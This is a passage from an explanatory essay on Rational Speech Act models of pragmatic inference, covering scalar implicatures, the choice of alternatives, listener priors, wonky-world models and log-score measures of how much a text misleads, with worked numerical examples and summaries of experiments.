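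This is good evidence that pragmatic inference contributes to the effect. However, the gap is modest, and the researchers measured people's skill at the inference without changing it, so some related ability could explain the gap. The math question also forced people to pick a group even if they thought the two were equal, although they could report low confidence.

The experiments also suggest that people can infer an implicature without accepting it. Participants who cited the statements of equality did at least as well on the journalist questions as those who didn't, but were swayed less by the wording in the experiment about girls and boys. In the comparison of Montana and Wyoming, where there was no stereotype to resist, the wording swayed both groups about equally. Holmes and colleagues conclude that many people notice the implied stereotype and discount it, but acknowledge that their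 evidence is indirect.

A listener model of this sentence therefore needs two steps. It must infer what the speaker believes, and then whether the listener will believe it too. Basic RSA combines these steps because its speaker always knows the true state and wants to convey it. A model that stops after the first step will count readers as misled even if they recognised the stereotype and rejected it.

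### Direction and size

RSA has mostly predicted correctly which way a change in the situation will move people's interpretations. For example, it predicts that "some" will suggest "not all" less strongly when the speaker has seen only part of the evidence, and this is what happens. Goodman and Frank describe studies in which listeners also took into account how quickly a speaker could type each message, as the model predicts. But RSA sometimes gets even the direction wrong. In the bomb experiment, "boot" moved people towards the green boot, although reasoning about the speaker favoured the blue one.

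The evidence about the size of belief changes is much weaker, partly because correlations don't measure it. In the cookie game, "some" raises L1's belief that a cookie remains by 14 points, from 80% to 94%. If real listeners always moved half as far as predicted (7 points here), the correlation between predicted and actual changes would still be perfect. A ranking of texts by how much they mislead would also still be correct, as long as the error was proportionally the same for every text. Scalar diversity suggests that the error varies between words, so it is risky to rank a text that misleads with "some" against one that misleads with "ugly". Comparing two wordings of the same claim, using the same pair of words, is safer.

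The size of a predicted effect is hard to test, as Degen's prediction that more cookies should strengthen the implicature illustrates. With an alpha of 1, going from three cookies to ten lowers L1's probability for "all" by about ten percentage points, a change that might be visible in people's bets. With the alpha of 3.4 that fitted the stories about Laura, the probability should fall from about 0.01 to 0.00004, and people would bet a dollar or less either way. People may also treat all partly eaten plates as a single possibility, in which case adding cookies needn't change anything. A null result would therefore be hard to interpret. A more useful test of size would fix alpha and the linking function in advance, predict what new readers will believe after reading a new text, and check whether the predictions are more accurate than those of a literal listener with the same prior.

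## Alternatives the speaker could have said

The listener in the cookie game doubts that Alex ate all four cookies only because the flatmate could have said "all" instead of "some". Without that alternative, the flatmate would have to say "some" whether Alex ate one, two, three or four cookies, and the pragmatic listener, L1, would learn no more than the literal listener, L0. But the flatmate could also have said "three", "most of them" or "some but not all", and RSA has no rule for which alternatives to include. Degen considers this flexibility a potential advantage, because researchers can test different sets of alternatives against people's answers.

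### Adding words to the cookie game

If the speaker can also say "three", meaning exactly three, L0 assigns three cookies a probability of 1 after "three" but only 0.25 after "some". A speaker who saw Alex eat three cookies now says "some" one time in five, as rarely as one who saw Alex eat all four. After hearing "some", L1 therefore assigns a probability of 0.083 each to three and four cookies, and 0.42 each to one and two.

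If Alex ate three, the flatmate's remark previously raised L1's log score by 0.45 but now lowers it by 0.88, although the sentence and the facts are the same. The table repeats the calculation for other sets of alternatives, with alpha at 1 and no utterance costs.

| Added to "none", "some" and "all" | L1's probability for three | L1's probability for four | Change in log score if Alex ate three | Change in log score if Alex ate four |
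|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.31 | 0.06 | +0.45 | −1.16 |
| "three" | 0.08 | 0.08 | −0.88 | −0.88 |
| "one", "two", "three" | 0.25 | 0.25 | +0.22 | +0.22 |
| "one", "two", "three", "four" | 0.28 | 0.16 | +0.34 | −0.25 |
| "some but not all" | 0.29 | 0.13 | +0.37 | −0.40 |

Adding "one", "two" and "three" removes the implicature completely. Each number of cookies now has one exact word, so the speaker is equally unlikely to say "some" for every number it could describe, and L1 learns only the word's literal meaning. A real hearer would probably wonder why the flatmate didn't give a number, and might conclude that they hadn't counted. The basic model can't represent that possibility, because its speaker always knows the exact number.

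Listeners rarely know which words a speaker considered. *Expectations over Unspoken Alternatives Predict Pragmatic Inferences* proposes that they use context and grammar to judge how likely the speaker is to have considered each alternative. If L1 assigns a probability of 0.5 to the flatmate having considered saying "three", its probability for three cookies after "some" is 0.21, almost the same as the prior of 0.2. The remark then barely changes L1's log score if Alex ate three.

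### The symmetry problem

The classic theory also faces what linguists call the symmetry problem. In the student game, either all the students passed a test or only some did. A hearer who is told that "some passed" is supposed to reject "all passed", the stronger statement that the speaker avoided. But the speaker also avoided "some but not all passed", which is stronger than "some passed" too. Rejecting both leads to a contradiction, and rejecting only "some but not all passed" leads to the conclusion that everyone passed, the opposite of what people infer. *Conceptual alternatives* points out that a theory with no way to choose between the two alternatives makes no useful predictions.

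RSA avoids the contradiction because it only shifts probabilities, but it can still fail to predict the implicature. If both "all" and "some but not all" are available in the student game, each identifies a single outcome. The speaker then says "some" a third of the time in either case, and L1 stays at 50%. In the cookie game, RSA still predicts a weaker implicature, because "some but not all" leaves three possible numbers and is therefore less informative than "all".

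Modelers usually fix this by assigning the longer phrase a higher cost. A speaker who knows that only some students passed will then often say "some", while one who knows that all passed can still use the low-cost word "all". In the student game, a cost of 1 for "some but not all" lowers L1's probability that everyone passed to 0.37, and a cost of 2 lowers it to 0.30. As the cost grows, the probability approaches 0.25, its value when the phrase isn't available.

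By tuning the cost of "some but not all", a modeller can get any probability between 0.25 and 0.5 for "all passed". If the modeller put a cost of 1 on "all" instead, L1 would give "all passed" a probability of 0.63, so "some" would suggest "all". Few people would defend that choice, since "some but not all" takes more effort to say. But word counts show only which phrase should have the higher cost, not how much informativeness a speaker would give up to save three words. To avoid tuning, the modeller would have to estimate the cost from separate data, such as how often speakers use the phrase.

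A speaker may also fail to use a phrase because it doesn't come to mind. Scontras and colleagues separate this lack of salience from cost, because a more rational speaker should try harder to save effort but needn't be more inclined to use whatever comes to mind first. Alpha therefore multiplies cost but not salience. At an alpha of 1, giving "some but not all" a cost of 1 has the same effect as making it 37% as salient as the other phrases, and L1's probability that all passed is 0.37 either way. At an alpha of 4, that probability is 0.07 with the cost and 0.29 with the reduced salience. The score can therefore change a great deal depending on whether the modeller attributes people's rare use of "some but not all" to cost or to low salience.

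Fox and Katzir instead restrict the alternatives, building on Katzir's earlier proposal to exclude those with a more complex structure than the sentence itself. "All" qualifies as an alternative to "some", but "some but not all" does not. Swanson replies in *Structurally Defined Alternatives and Lexicalizations of XOR* that structural complexity makes no difference to some implicatures of this kind, and that perhaps no single factor decides them all. *Resolving symmetry without constraining alternatives* also argues that the complexity filter fails to explain the full range of implicatures. It proposes that listeners can't add an implicature to a sentence if another sentence that is no more complex already expresses the resulting meaning. For example, "some" can't come to mean "all" because "all" is just as simple.

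A strict ban on longer alternatives would also make omissions awkward to score. If the speaker has a sister too, "I have a brother" misleads because the speaker could have added "and a sister", but the ban would exclude that longer sentence.

### Which alternatives people consider

Degen and Tanenhaus found that people rate "some" as less natural for small sets when number words are available, so people seem to consider more alternatives than the textbook pair of "some" and "all". *Determining the alternatives for scalar implicature* (Peloquin and Frank, 2016) reports that Michael Franke used an RSA-style model in 2014 to infer which alternatives would explain such ratings. The best-fitting version gave substantial weight to "one" and, more surprisingly, to "none", which contradicts "some" rather than being a stronger version of it.

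Peloquin and Frank extended the test to five pairs of words, such as "good" and "excellent" or "liked" and "loved", in restaurant reviews. They first asked 30 people what other words a reviewer might have used. Other participants judged whether each word was compatible with each rating from one to five stars, which gave the model its literal meanings. A third group read what a reviewer had said and guessed the number of stars. Peloquin and Frank then ran the same RSA model with different sets of alternatives and compared its predictions with the guesses of the 43 people who had judged four words per scale.

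| Alternatives in the model | Correlation with people's guesses | Best-fitting alpha |
|---|---|---|
| The textbook pair | 0.56 | 9.4 |
| The pair and a general negative word | 0.71 | 6.7 |
| Four words, such as "hated", "disliked", "liked", "loved" | 0.89 | 4.7 |
| Five words, adding a neutral one such as "indifferent" | 0.91 | 4.5 |

Another 41 people judged only the textbook pairs, and their results were almost the same. They apparently thought of the other words without seeing them in the experiment.

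Part of the improvement may be an artefact of RSA's requirement that the modelled speaker always say something. If the only words available are "liked" and "loved", and a few participants accept "liked" for a one-star meal, the speaker will use "liked" for terrible meals, and L1 will treat it as a possible sign of one. Adding "hated" gives the speaker a better word for those meals. The textbook pair on its own was therefore a weak competitor, although adding a general negative word closed less than half of the gap.

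The best-fitting alpha also depended on the choice of alternatives, and was twice as high with two words as with five. In the cookie game, if Alex ate all four cookies, raising alpha from 4.5 to 9 would lower L1's log score after "some" by a further 6.2. A modeller who leaves out alternatives and then fits alpha to compensate could greatly exaggerate how misleading a text is.

### What a paragraph leaves out

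A paragraph has too many alternatives to list, unlike an utterance in an experimental game with a few words. A writer who knows 20 facts can choose from more than a million combinations of them to mention, even before deciding how to word them. All but one of these combinations leave something out, but most omissions mislead nobody. An omission misleads readers only if they expected a fuller answer.

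Suppose an article truthfully reports that a new tablet relieves headaches, but doesn't mention that it causes nausea. A reader initially gives nausea a probability of 0.5. If the only alternative is an article that also reports the nausea, the example has the same structure as the student game, with silence in place of "some". The modelled writer is silent about nausea a third of the time if the tablet causes it, and always if it doesn't. L1's probability of nausea therefore falls to 0.25.

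But the writer could also have said that the tablet does not cause nausea. Silence is then equally likely whether or not the tablet causes nausea, so the reader stays at 50%. This is the symmetry problem again, and penalizing longer utterances can't solve it here because the two statements are about the same length. The symmetry breaks because readers expect writers to report the side effects a drug has, not the ones it lacks.

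How much readers expect a text to mention depends on the kind of text. If writers never mention the absence of nausea, the reader's inference from silence depends on m, the probability they assign to a writer considering mentioning its presence. For a patient leaflet, m might be close to 1, which gives the 0.25 above. For a headline it might be 0.1, and the reader's probability of nausea would then be 0.48. If the tablet does cause nausea, silence lowers the log score by 0.69 for the leaflet but only 0.04 for the headline. A question can also raise readers' expectations. Degen cites experiments in which people inferred "not all" more often when the question made "all" relevant, so the article's silence should mislead a reader more if they had asked about side effects.

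### Generating alternatives with language models

*Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression alternatives* (Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke, 2026) uses language models to supply alternatives that the modeller can't list. Its framework, SAGE, divides a listener's reasoning into separate modules. Proposers are language models that generate alternative wordings or interpretations. Evaluators, also language models, rate these for properties such as truth or complexity, and selectors apply fixed rules to the ratings. It would be simpler to ask a language model to answer as the reader, but SAGE produces a list of alternatives that people can inspect and dispute.

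One of the paper's three case studies covers roundabout sentences like "Black Bart caused the sheriff to die", which suggests an unusual killing. Basic RSA can't explain why. In SAGE, a proposer writes ordinary descriptions of a typical killing and of an unusual one, and an evaluator checks whether any of them is simpler than the speaker's sentence. A fixed rule excludes the typical killing if it has a simpler description, because the speaker would have used that description. Another evaluator judges which situation is more likely in general, and the selector picks the most likely one that remains. In 15 scenarios, SAGE found the expected meaning about 80% of the time for both plain and roundabout sentences. The same language model, asked directly, almost always chose the typical situation, even when the sentence was roundabout.

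The largest study covers a wider range of implicatures. In one scenario, you ask Betsy how Alex's performance at a talent show went, and she replies, "Alex sang a song." Tsvilodub and colleagues wrote 24 scenarios, each with a plain reply and four others that were irrelevant, oddly phrased, too brief or too wordy. Each reply came with four possible interpretations: the intended one (here, that the performance was dull), a literal one and two unrelated ones. The researchers collected answers from 285 people, who saw two replies each, and also used 20 scenarios from an earlier study. SAGE chose an interpretation as follows:

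1. An evaluator checks the reply against a list of assumptions based on Grice's maxims, and flags those it breaks.
2. A second evaluator picks the most plausible violation, which is the one whose probability rises most, in proportion, once a language model has seen the reply.
3. A proposer writes four interpretations that could explain the violation.
4. Another evaluator matches each of these to one of the four answer options.
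5. A fixed rule selects the option with the most matches.

The researchers ran this procedure with GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and compared it with asking each model directly. Overall, the odds of choosing the intended interpretation were about twice as high with SAGE, which also predicted the spread of people's answers better. The benefit came mainly from the two weaker models. GPT-4o was not clearly better with SAGE, so today's much stronger models may not gain accuracy either.

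Checking Grice's maxims contributed little. When the researchers skipped that step and went straight to proposing interpretations, the odds were still about 1.7 times those of asking directly. The odds were about the same when they replaced the maxims with irrelevant assumptions, such as that the reply was "relevant to building a house".

The evaluators were less reliable than the proposers. People seldom judged that a reply broke a maxim, but the GPT-3.5 evaluator flagged almost every maxim as broken. In another case study, on describing coloured shapes, SAGE often kept adding detail to a description that a human judge already considered unambiguous. Evaluators did better on intuitive questions, such as which of two situations is more typical. People rated the proposers' interpretations about as natural as the intended ones written by the researchers. This may be weak evidence of quality,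 since people also rated the proposals below the literal interpretations that the test counted as wrong.

Replies like Betsy's also test only open flouting. A reader of the article about the tablet has no clue that anything is missing.

To score hidden omissions, a modeller could have a proposer write the fuller answers that readers might expect, then use RSA's formulas as the selector. The evaluator would have to judge whether each answer is literally true in each possible state, a kind of theoretical judgement that SAGE's evaluators had difficulty with. A language model might answer no when asked whether "some" is true if Alex ate all four cookies, as many of the Leuven students did when asked about oaks. L0 and L1 would then both assign zero probability to the true state, and the log score would be minus infinity.

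Tsvilodub and colleagues found that proposers often produce several versions of the same alternative. This repetition didn't noticeably affect their descriptions of shapes, but it would affect RSA. If the list for the cookie game contained "all" and two paraphrases of it, the speaker would say "some" less often after seeing Alex eat all four, and L1's probability for that state would fall from 0.0625 to 0.025. The flatmate's remark would look more misleading only because of the duplicates, so a modeller would need to merge paraphrases before computing the score.

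## Where the listener's priors come from

So far, the listener in the cookie game has given every number of cookies the same prior probability, as if they knew nothing about Alex. A listener like the one Degen imagines, who knows that Alex tends to finish the plate, has a skewed prior. Suppose this prior is 0.8 for four cookies and 0.05 for each other number, with alpha at 1 and no utterance costs.

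After "some", L0 rules out zero cookies and gives four a probability of 0.8 ÷ 0.95, or 0.84. L1's probability for four depends on how often a speaker who saw Alex eat all four would say "some", which in turn depends on L0's prior. If L0 has the same skewed prior, "some" is enough for it to give four a probability of 0.84, so "all" is only slightly better and the speaker says "some" 46% of the time. L1 then gives four a probability of 0.71. If L0 has a uniform prior instead, the speaker says "some" only 20% of the time, and L1's probability is 0.52.

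RSA models differ on whether L0 shares L1's prior or starts from a uniform one. In effect, this determines whether the speaker knows what the listener expects. A flatmate who thinks the listener knows what Alex is like has less reason to say "all" than one who is talking to a stranger. The choice matters much more when alpha is higher. At an alpha of 4, L1 assigns a probability of 0.64 to Alex having eaten all four cookies if L0 shares the skewed prior, and 0.02 if L0 starts from a uniform one. If Alex did eat all four, the remark lowers L1's log score by 0.22 with the shared prior and by 3.67 with the uniform one.

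### Five ways to get a prior

When nobody has measured what listeners expect, Scontras and colleagues suggest a uniform prior as a minimal assumption. A uniform prior contains no information about readers, and it is not fully neutral, because the modeller has to choose which possibilities to spread the probability over. Cremers, Wilcox and Spector (2022), in *Exhaustivity and anti-exhaustivity in the RSA framework*, point out that this amounts to choosing a question. With four cookies, "How many cookies did Alex eat?" has five possible answers, while "Which cookies did Alex eat?" has sixteen, only one of which is "all of them". After "some", L1 gives "all" a probability of 0.06 with a uniform prior over the five answers, 0.004 with one over the sixteen, and 0.25 if the modeller distinguishes only none, some but not all, and all.

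A modeller can also fit the prior to data, choosing the value that brings the model's predictions closest to people's actual interpretations. But a fitted prior can compensate for faults elsewhere in the model, which may explain Goodman and Stuhlmüller's oddly low 62% for the letters with checks. Fitting also requires data on how people interpreted the text, and anyone with those data can measure without a model how misleading the text was.

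Records of how often something happens are often easier to find, but they describe the world, not the reader's beliefs. Degen stresses that the prior represents subjective beliefs, which can affect interpretation even if they are wrong. Suppose Alex really finishes 80% of plates. If the prior is set to that frequency and L0 shares it, the flatmate's remark lowers the log score by only 0.12. For a visitor who has never met Alex and starts from the uniform prior, the drop is 1.16.

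A language model can supply a prior for almost any text within seconds. The prior reflects either the probabilities the model itself assigns or its estimate of what other people expect. The model's training data may include facts that most readers don't know, and a single number hides any disagreement among readers. Such a prior helped Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues' listener model interpret irony, but that doesn't show that the prior matched what people expected before reading.

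The remaining option is to ask people, usually a different group from those who interpret the text. Scontras and colleagues describe several ways to do this. For a model of exaggerated prices, participants rated how likely someone was to pay various amounts for an object. For statements such as "Robins lay eggs", participants in one study came up with kinds of animals and then estimated how many of each kind lay eggs. In *What does the crowd believe?*, Franke, Dablander and colleagues compared several such methods on beliefs about quantities such as the likely price of a new watch. They used a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates the beliefs of a group and of its individual members together.

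Asking people for their priors has its own problems. The modeller has to convert slider positions into probabilities, which requires a linking function here too. The design of the question can also influence the answer. In *Compressed Beliefs*, Zihlmann (2026) reports that people's stated beliefs depend on an uninformative default suggested by the design, even when they have an incentive to be accurate. This happened in laboratory experiments, sports betting and official surveys of inflation expectations. If the default is an even split over the options on offer, asking about five numbers of cookies will pull answers for "all four" towards 20%, while asking "all or not all?" will pull them towards 50%. The measured prior would then have the same problem as the uniform prior.

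### Marbles that ought to sink

Even a well-measured prior may not affect interpretation the way RSA predicts. Degen, Tessler and Goodman (2015), in *Wonky worlds*, tested this with short descriptions of events, such as John throwing 15 marbles into a pool. They asked 60 people how many of the objects would sink, break or stick to a wall, across 90 combinations of object and outcome. Other participants read the same descriptions followed by a remark from an observer, such as "Some of the marbles sank." In one experiment, 120 people estimated the number that sank. In another, 120 people rated how likely it was that none, up to half, more than half or all of them did.

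Nearly everyone expects all the marbles to sink. Basic RSA predicts that, because this expectation is so strong, a listener told that some of them sank will still believe that they all did. People instead drew a strong implicature that some had floated. Across all the events, the estimated number rose with the prior expectation with a slope of only 0.18, and the probability of "all" rose with a slope of 0.06, where a slope of 1 would mean that the answers moved one for one with the prior. People still had the prior expectations, because their answers followed the prior closely when the speaker said only "Typical" or commented on something else.

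The researchers suggest that "Some of the marbles sank" is such an odd thing to say about ordinary marbles that listeners conclude something is unusual, perhaps that the marbles are hollow plastic. In their extended model, wonky RSA, the listener assumes that either the usual prior applies or the world is "wonky" and every number of sinking marbles is equally likely. The listener infers the number and the kind of world together. The best fit gave the two kinds of world equal prior probability. It cut the mean squared error for the estimated number from 14.53 to 2.15, and for the probability of "all" from 0.07 to 0.01.

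Another 60 people rated how normal the objects were. After "some", they rated the objects less normal when the event was very unlikely or almost certain beforehand than when it was in between. Wonky RSA predicted this pattern without further fitting, which is better evidence for the model than its improved fit.

In the cookie game, suppose a listener whose usual prior for four cookies is 0.8 thinks the world is as likely to be wonky as normal. With alpha at 1, this listener gives four cookies a probability of 0.35 after "some", compared with 0.71 in basic RSA. If people revise their expectations like this, basic RSA underestimates how badly the flatmate misleads a listener who knows Alex. The listener may also form a second false belief, perhaps that Alex is ill, which a score defined only over numbers of cookies would not count.

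Cremers and colleagues object to how the researchers connected this model to the measured prior. If someone says there is an 80% chance that Alex will finish the plate, the model has them start at 50%, the average of 80% in the usual world and 20% in the wonky one. People would have to be ignoring the wonky world when asked, even though they consider it as likely as not. The Bounded Pragmatic Listener's prior compression has a similar effect. Cremers and colleagues propose a listener who keeps their own prior and is unsure only which prior the speaker assumes. In the cookie game, this listener gives four cookies a probability of 64%, much closer to the basic RSA result than to that of the original wonky model.

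It is also unclear which beliefs listeners revise. The candidates Degen and colleagues list are beliefs about the objects, the events, what the speaker believes and how the speaker uses language. *Irrational Speaker or Wonky World* (He and Kaiser, 2025) compares models in which an odd remark changes the listener's view of the situation, of the speaker's rationality, or of both. It reports that, contrary to earlier findings, uninformative utterances did not always trigger the expected extra inferences. For example, a listener who decides that the flatmate talks carelessly will form different beliefs from one who decides that Alex is ill.

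### When "the sandwich" suggests the soup

A strong prior can make basic RSA predict the opposite of an implicature. If someone asks what you ordered and you say "the sandwich", people normally take this to mean only the sandwich, which linguists call an exhaustive reading. Under some conditions, basic RSA instead predicts an anti-exhaustive reading, in which hearing "the sandwich" makes the listener think it more likely that you also ordered the soup.

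Suppose the listener knows that you bought the sandwich and thinks there is a 90% chance that you bought the soup too. You can say "the sandwich", "the sandwich and the soup" or "the sandwich but not the soup". If you bought both, "the sandwich" already leaves a literal listener 90% sure of the truth, so adding "and the soup" isn't worth much extra effort. If you bought only the sandwich, "the sandwich" leaves the literal listener 90% sure of something false, so you have a strong reason to add "but not the soup". A listener who hears only "the sandwich" therefore concludes that you probably bought both.

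Cremers and colleagues give the exact condition. Hearing "the sandwich" raises L1's probability that you bought both if

ln P(both) − ln P(sandwich only) > C("but not the soup") − C("and the soup")

where each C is the extra cost of the longer answer. With costs of 1 and 0.5, this happens whenever the prior for "both" is above 0.62. At a prior of 0.9 and an alpha of 1, L1's probability for "both" rises to 0.96. If you bought only the sandwich, your honest answer lowers L1's log score by 0.96, almost as much as the flatmate's remark did under the uniform prior. If you bought both and are hiding the soup, the same answer counts as slightly informative. The score has condemned the wrong speaker.

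The same thing happens in the skewed cookie example if "some but not all" is added as an alternative with a cost of 1. L1 then gives four cookies a probability of 0.89 after "some", above the prior of 0.8. *Wonky worlds* left this phrase out of its models. Cremers and colleagues point out that omitting it amounts to giving it an infinite cost, which hides the problem.

Two surveys tested whether people make anti-exhaustive inferences. Participants were told about Alex, who was choosing lunch. The soup came free with the sandwich in some versions and at a small discount in others, so participants differed in how likely they thought Alex was to buy both. Each participant first gave this probability on a slider. In one survey, participants then learned that Alex had answered "The sandwich" or "The sandwich and the soup", and judged again how likely Alex was to have bought the soup. In the other,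 they learned what Alex had bought and typed the answer they thought Alex would give.

Only 15 of the 147 people who read "The sandwich" raised their estimate for the soup. They tended to have low priors, whereas RSA predicts the effect at high priors, so random error is a better explanation. None of the 72 typed answers for someone who had bought both mentioned only the sandwich. But as RSA predicts, speakers were somewhat more likely to write something explicit like "just the sandwich" when they had expected Alex to buy both.

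The prior also affected listeners more than in *Wonky worlds*, with a slope of 0.49. Cremers and colleagues measured each listener's own prior, whereas Degen and colleagues used the average from a separate group. Noise in a measured prior makes its effect look smaller, so part of the difference may come from the method. However, the participants could see their first answer while giving the second, which may have encouraged them to stay near it. Results from other studies vary on the size of the effect. *The Role of Prior Beliefs in The Rational Speech Act Model* (Wilcox and Spector, 2019) found only a small influence on listeners, but a thesis, *The Role of Prior Belief and the QUD in Exhaustivity Inference*, found that RSA's predictions resembled people's judgements.

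Cremers and colleagues fitted nine models to their data. The table gives each model's AIC, a measure of fit that penalizes extra parameters, so lower is better. Where they tested two versions of a model, the table gives both AICs.

| Model | What it adds to basic RSA | AIC, costs fitted freely | AIC, equal costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wonky RSA | The usual prior may not apply | 492 | 591 |
| Supervaluationist | A silent "only", and doubt about which question the speaker is answering | 492 and 509 | 514 and 529 |
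| Lexical intentions | A silent "only", which the speaker chooses to include or not | 551 and 593 | 555 and 591 |
| Modified wonky RSA | The listener keeps their own prior | 561 | 670 |
| Lexical uncertainty, restricted | The listener is unsure whether there is a silent "only" | 593 | 591 |
| Lexical uncertainty, free | "The sandwich" may also mean "the sandwich and the soup" | 653 | 671 |
| Basic RSA | Nothing | 659 | 674 |

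Wonky RSA ties for first place only if "and the soup" has zero cost and "but not the soup" has a positive cost. The typed answers don't support this difference, since the two kinds of message averaged 35.8 and 35.7 characters. With equal costs, the models with a silent "only" do best. In the supervaluationist model, a speaker who wants to give the whole order uses a sentence only if it is true on both readings, which rules out "the sandwich" for someone who also bought soup. The prior still has some effect, because the speaker may not have cared about the soup.

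This is good evidence against using basic RSA with a strong prior and freely chosen alternatives. It is weaker evidence about grammar, since it comes from one kind of sentence and one lunch menu. The listeners' inferences also didn't match how the speakers answered. No speaker failed to mention the soup when Alex had bought it, so a listener who knew how people answer would have put the probability of unmentioned soup near zero, whatever the prior, but real listeners put it well above zero. A reference reader built from accurate data on writers could therefore be a poor model of their readers.

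### Alerts that rely on what the recipient knows

Some AI systems leave out information that they expect the recipient to fill in. Das, Demberg and Feit (2026) tested a voice assistant that uses an RSA-style model of its listener in *Must AI Spell It Out?*. Their 114 participants watched 24 changing numbers for four drones and clicked on any that became critical. Before each scene, participants received a briefing that covered either 75% or 30% of the coming problems. One assistant announced every problem in full, such as "drone 3, battery low", until it ran out of speaking time. The other shortened an alert to "battery low" when the listener should have known from the briefing which drone to expect, and used the time saved to announce other problems.

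After these shortened alerts, participants' first click was correct 92.7% of the time, compared with 29.0% for a listener relying on the words alone. Participants could also look at the numbers, so the prior wasn't the only reason. But among the cells an alert might refer to, participants had 58% higher odds of clicking first on a cell they already believed would become critical, even after accounting for the number on display.

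The same two words can therefore inform one person and mislead another. If drone 2's battery is failing, someone whose briefing mentioned only drone 3's battery may check the wrong drone. The experiment gave the assistant accurate information about the briefing, so it doesn't show how often such mistakes would happen in practice. Das and colleagues note that a deployed system would have to infer what its user knows and would sometimes be wrong.

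### Whose prior should a score use?

A published text has many readers, who may start from very different beliefs. The table shows how "some" affects four readers if Alex ate all four cookies. Each reader gives "all four" the prior in the first column and divides the remaining probability equally among the other states. Alpha is 1, and L0 has the same prior as the reader except in the last column.

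| Prior for "all four" | L1 after "some" | Change in belief that a cookie remains | Change in log score | Change in log score if L0 is uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | +1 point | −4.04 | −1.31 |
| 0.2 | 0.06 | +14 points | −1.16 | −1.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | +17 points | −0.43 | −0.87 |
| 0.8 | 0.71 | +9 points | −0.12 | −0.44 |

The remark does the most harm by log score to the reader in the first row, who was already almost certain that a cookie remained and would have gone to the kitchen anyway. The change in that belief is largest for the undecided reader, and this measure seems more useful for predicting who will act on a false belief. Giving L0 a uniform prior considerably narrows the range of log scores, but it also assumes that the speaker ignores what each reader expects.

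The flatmate's remark makes all four readers in the table less accurate, but it could make a reader with a different prior more accurate. Someone who was 90% sure that Alex had eaten nothing, and who gave each of the other states a probability of 0.025, would raise the probability of "all four" to 0.06, improving their log score by 0.92.

Each group of readers needs its own score, because averaging their priors would hide such differences, just as blending literal and pragmatic listeners would. If half the audience gives "all four" a prior of 0.2 and half gives it 0.8, a single reader with the average prior, 0.5, loses 0.43 in log score, but the two groups lose 0.64 on average.

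Which groups to include depends on the purpose of the score. To estimate how much false belief a text causes, the priors should come from the people who read it, including any who found it through a misleading headline or a forwarded message. To judge whether the writer was careless, it is fairer to use what the writer could reasonably have expected readers to know. "Battery low" is a good alert for a colleague who attended the briefing, and its author isn't obviously to blame if someone forwards it to a colleague who didn't. Readers' priors about the writer's motives can change the result just as much.

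Scontras and colleagues advise modellers to show their predictions under several priors. For a misleadingness score, this means reporting the range of scores, the priors that produced it, and whether the sign changes within it. If the priors come from a survey, the modeller can also report the share of readers whose beliefs the text makes less accurate. This isn't possible with priors chosen only for their plausibility, because the modeller doesn't know how many readers hold each one.

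## When a rational listener can be misled

Suppose the flatmate always covers for Alex, saying "none" if Alex ate nothing and "some" otherwise, even when Alex ate all four cookies. This habit misleads only listeners who don't know about it. A listener who does know learns from "some" only that Alex ate at least one cookie, as L0 does, so if Alex ate all four, this listener's log score still rises by 0.22.

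More generally, a listener with the right prior and the right model of the speaker becomes more accurate on average, or at worst learns nothing, however devious the speaker is.

### Why accuracy rises on average

Let P(s) be how often state s occurs, and P(u | s) how often the speaker really says u in that state. A listener who knows both can use Bayes' rule to get the correct posterior, P(s | u). The proof then takes four steps:

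1. If the state is s and the speaker says u, the listener's log score changes by ln [P(s | u) ÷ P(s)].
2. Averaging over all pairs of states and utterances, weighted by how often each pair occurs, gives Σ P(s, u) × ln [P(s | u) ÷ P(s)]. This is the mutual information between state and utterance, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.
3. For any one utterance, the average is Σ P(s | u) × ln [P(s | u) ÷ P(s)], summed over the states that are still possible.
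4. Since ln x is never greater than x − 1, that sum is at least Σ [P(s | u) − P(s)]. The first terms add up to 1 and the second to at most 1, so the average is never negative.

The flatmate who always covers for Alex says "none" a fifth of the time, which gains the listener 1.61 nats, and "some" the rest of the time, which gains 0.22 nats. The average gain is 0.50 nats.

A listener with the wrong model of the speaker holds some other posterior, Q(s | u). The average change in log score is then

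mutual information − Σ P(u) × D(u)

where D(u) = Σ P(s | u) × ln [P(s | u) ÷ Q(s | u)]. D(u) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the correct posterior and the one the listener holds. The argument in step 4 shows that it is never negative either, so a wrong model can only reduce the gain.

L1 is a credulous listener, meaning that it models the speaker as wanting to inform. That model is wrong for this flatmate. The table shows how L1's log score changes, with the five states equally common.

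| Listener | Alex ate none | Alex ate one, two or three | Alex ate four | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the habit | +1.61 | +0.22 | +0.22 | +0.50 |
| L1, alpha 1 | +1.61 | +0.45 | −1.16 | +0.36 |
| L1, alpha 4 | +1.61 | +0.51 | −5.04 | −0.38 |

With alpha at 1, L1 loses an average of 0.14 nats to misplaced trust. It is badly misled when Alex eats everything, but it is still more accurate on average than if it had heard nothing. With alpha at 4, the loss is 0.88 nats, which is more than the information the flatmate provides, so L1 would be more accurate on average if it ignored the flatmate. The loss equals the information at an alpha of about 2.6. An alpha of 3.4 best fitted Goodman and Stuhlmüller's stories about Laura, so a listener that trusting would lose accuracy on average with this flatmate.

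Little (2023), in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, shows that if a receiver knows the sender's strategy, the receiver's average posterior must equal the prior. A receiver who expects to become more convinced should already be more convinced. The listener who knows the flatmate's habit starts out 80% sure that a cookie remains, and becomes 75% sure after "some" and 100% sure after "none". Weighted by how often the flatmate gives each answer, these posteriors average 80%. L1 with an alpha of 1 averages 95%, although a cookie remains only 80% of the time.

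### Why habitual deceivers get off lightly

A listener with a correct model of the speaker can still be misled on a particular occasion. Suppose the flatmate behaves as S1 does at an alpha of 1, saying "some" one time in five when Alex has eaten all four. L1's model of the flatmate is then correct, and its log score rises by 0.80 nats on average. But in 4% of conversations, Alex has eaten all four, the flatmate says "some", and L1's log score falls by 1.16 nats.

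The more often the flatmate covers for Alex, the more an informed listener expects it, and the less damage each instance does. If the flatmate does so half the time and Alex ate all four, "some" lowers the informed listener's log score by only 0.34. At 75% it leaves the score unchanged, and above 75% it raises it. A score that used this listener as its reference reader would therefore penalize an occasional deceiver but not a habitual one. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* quotes a business executive who made much the same excuse, asking whether a lie is really a lie if everyone knows about it.

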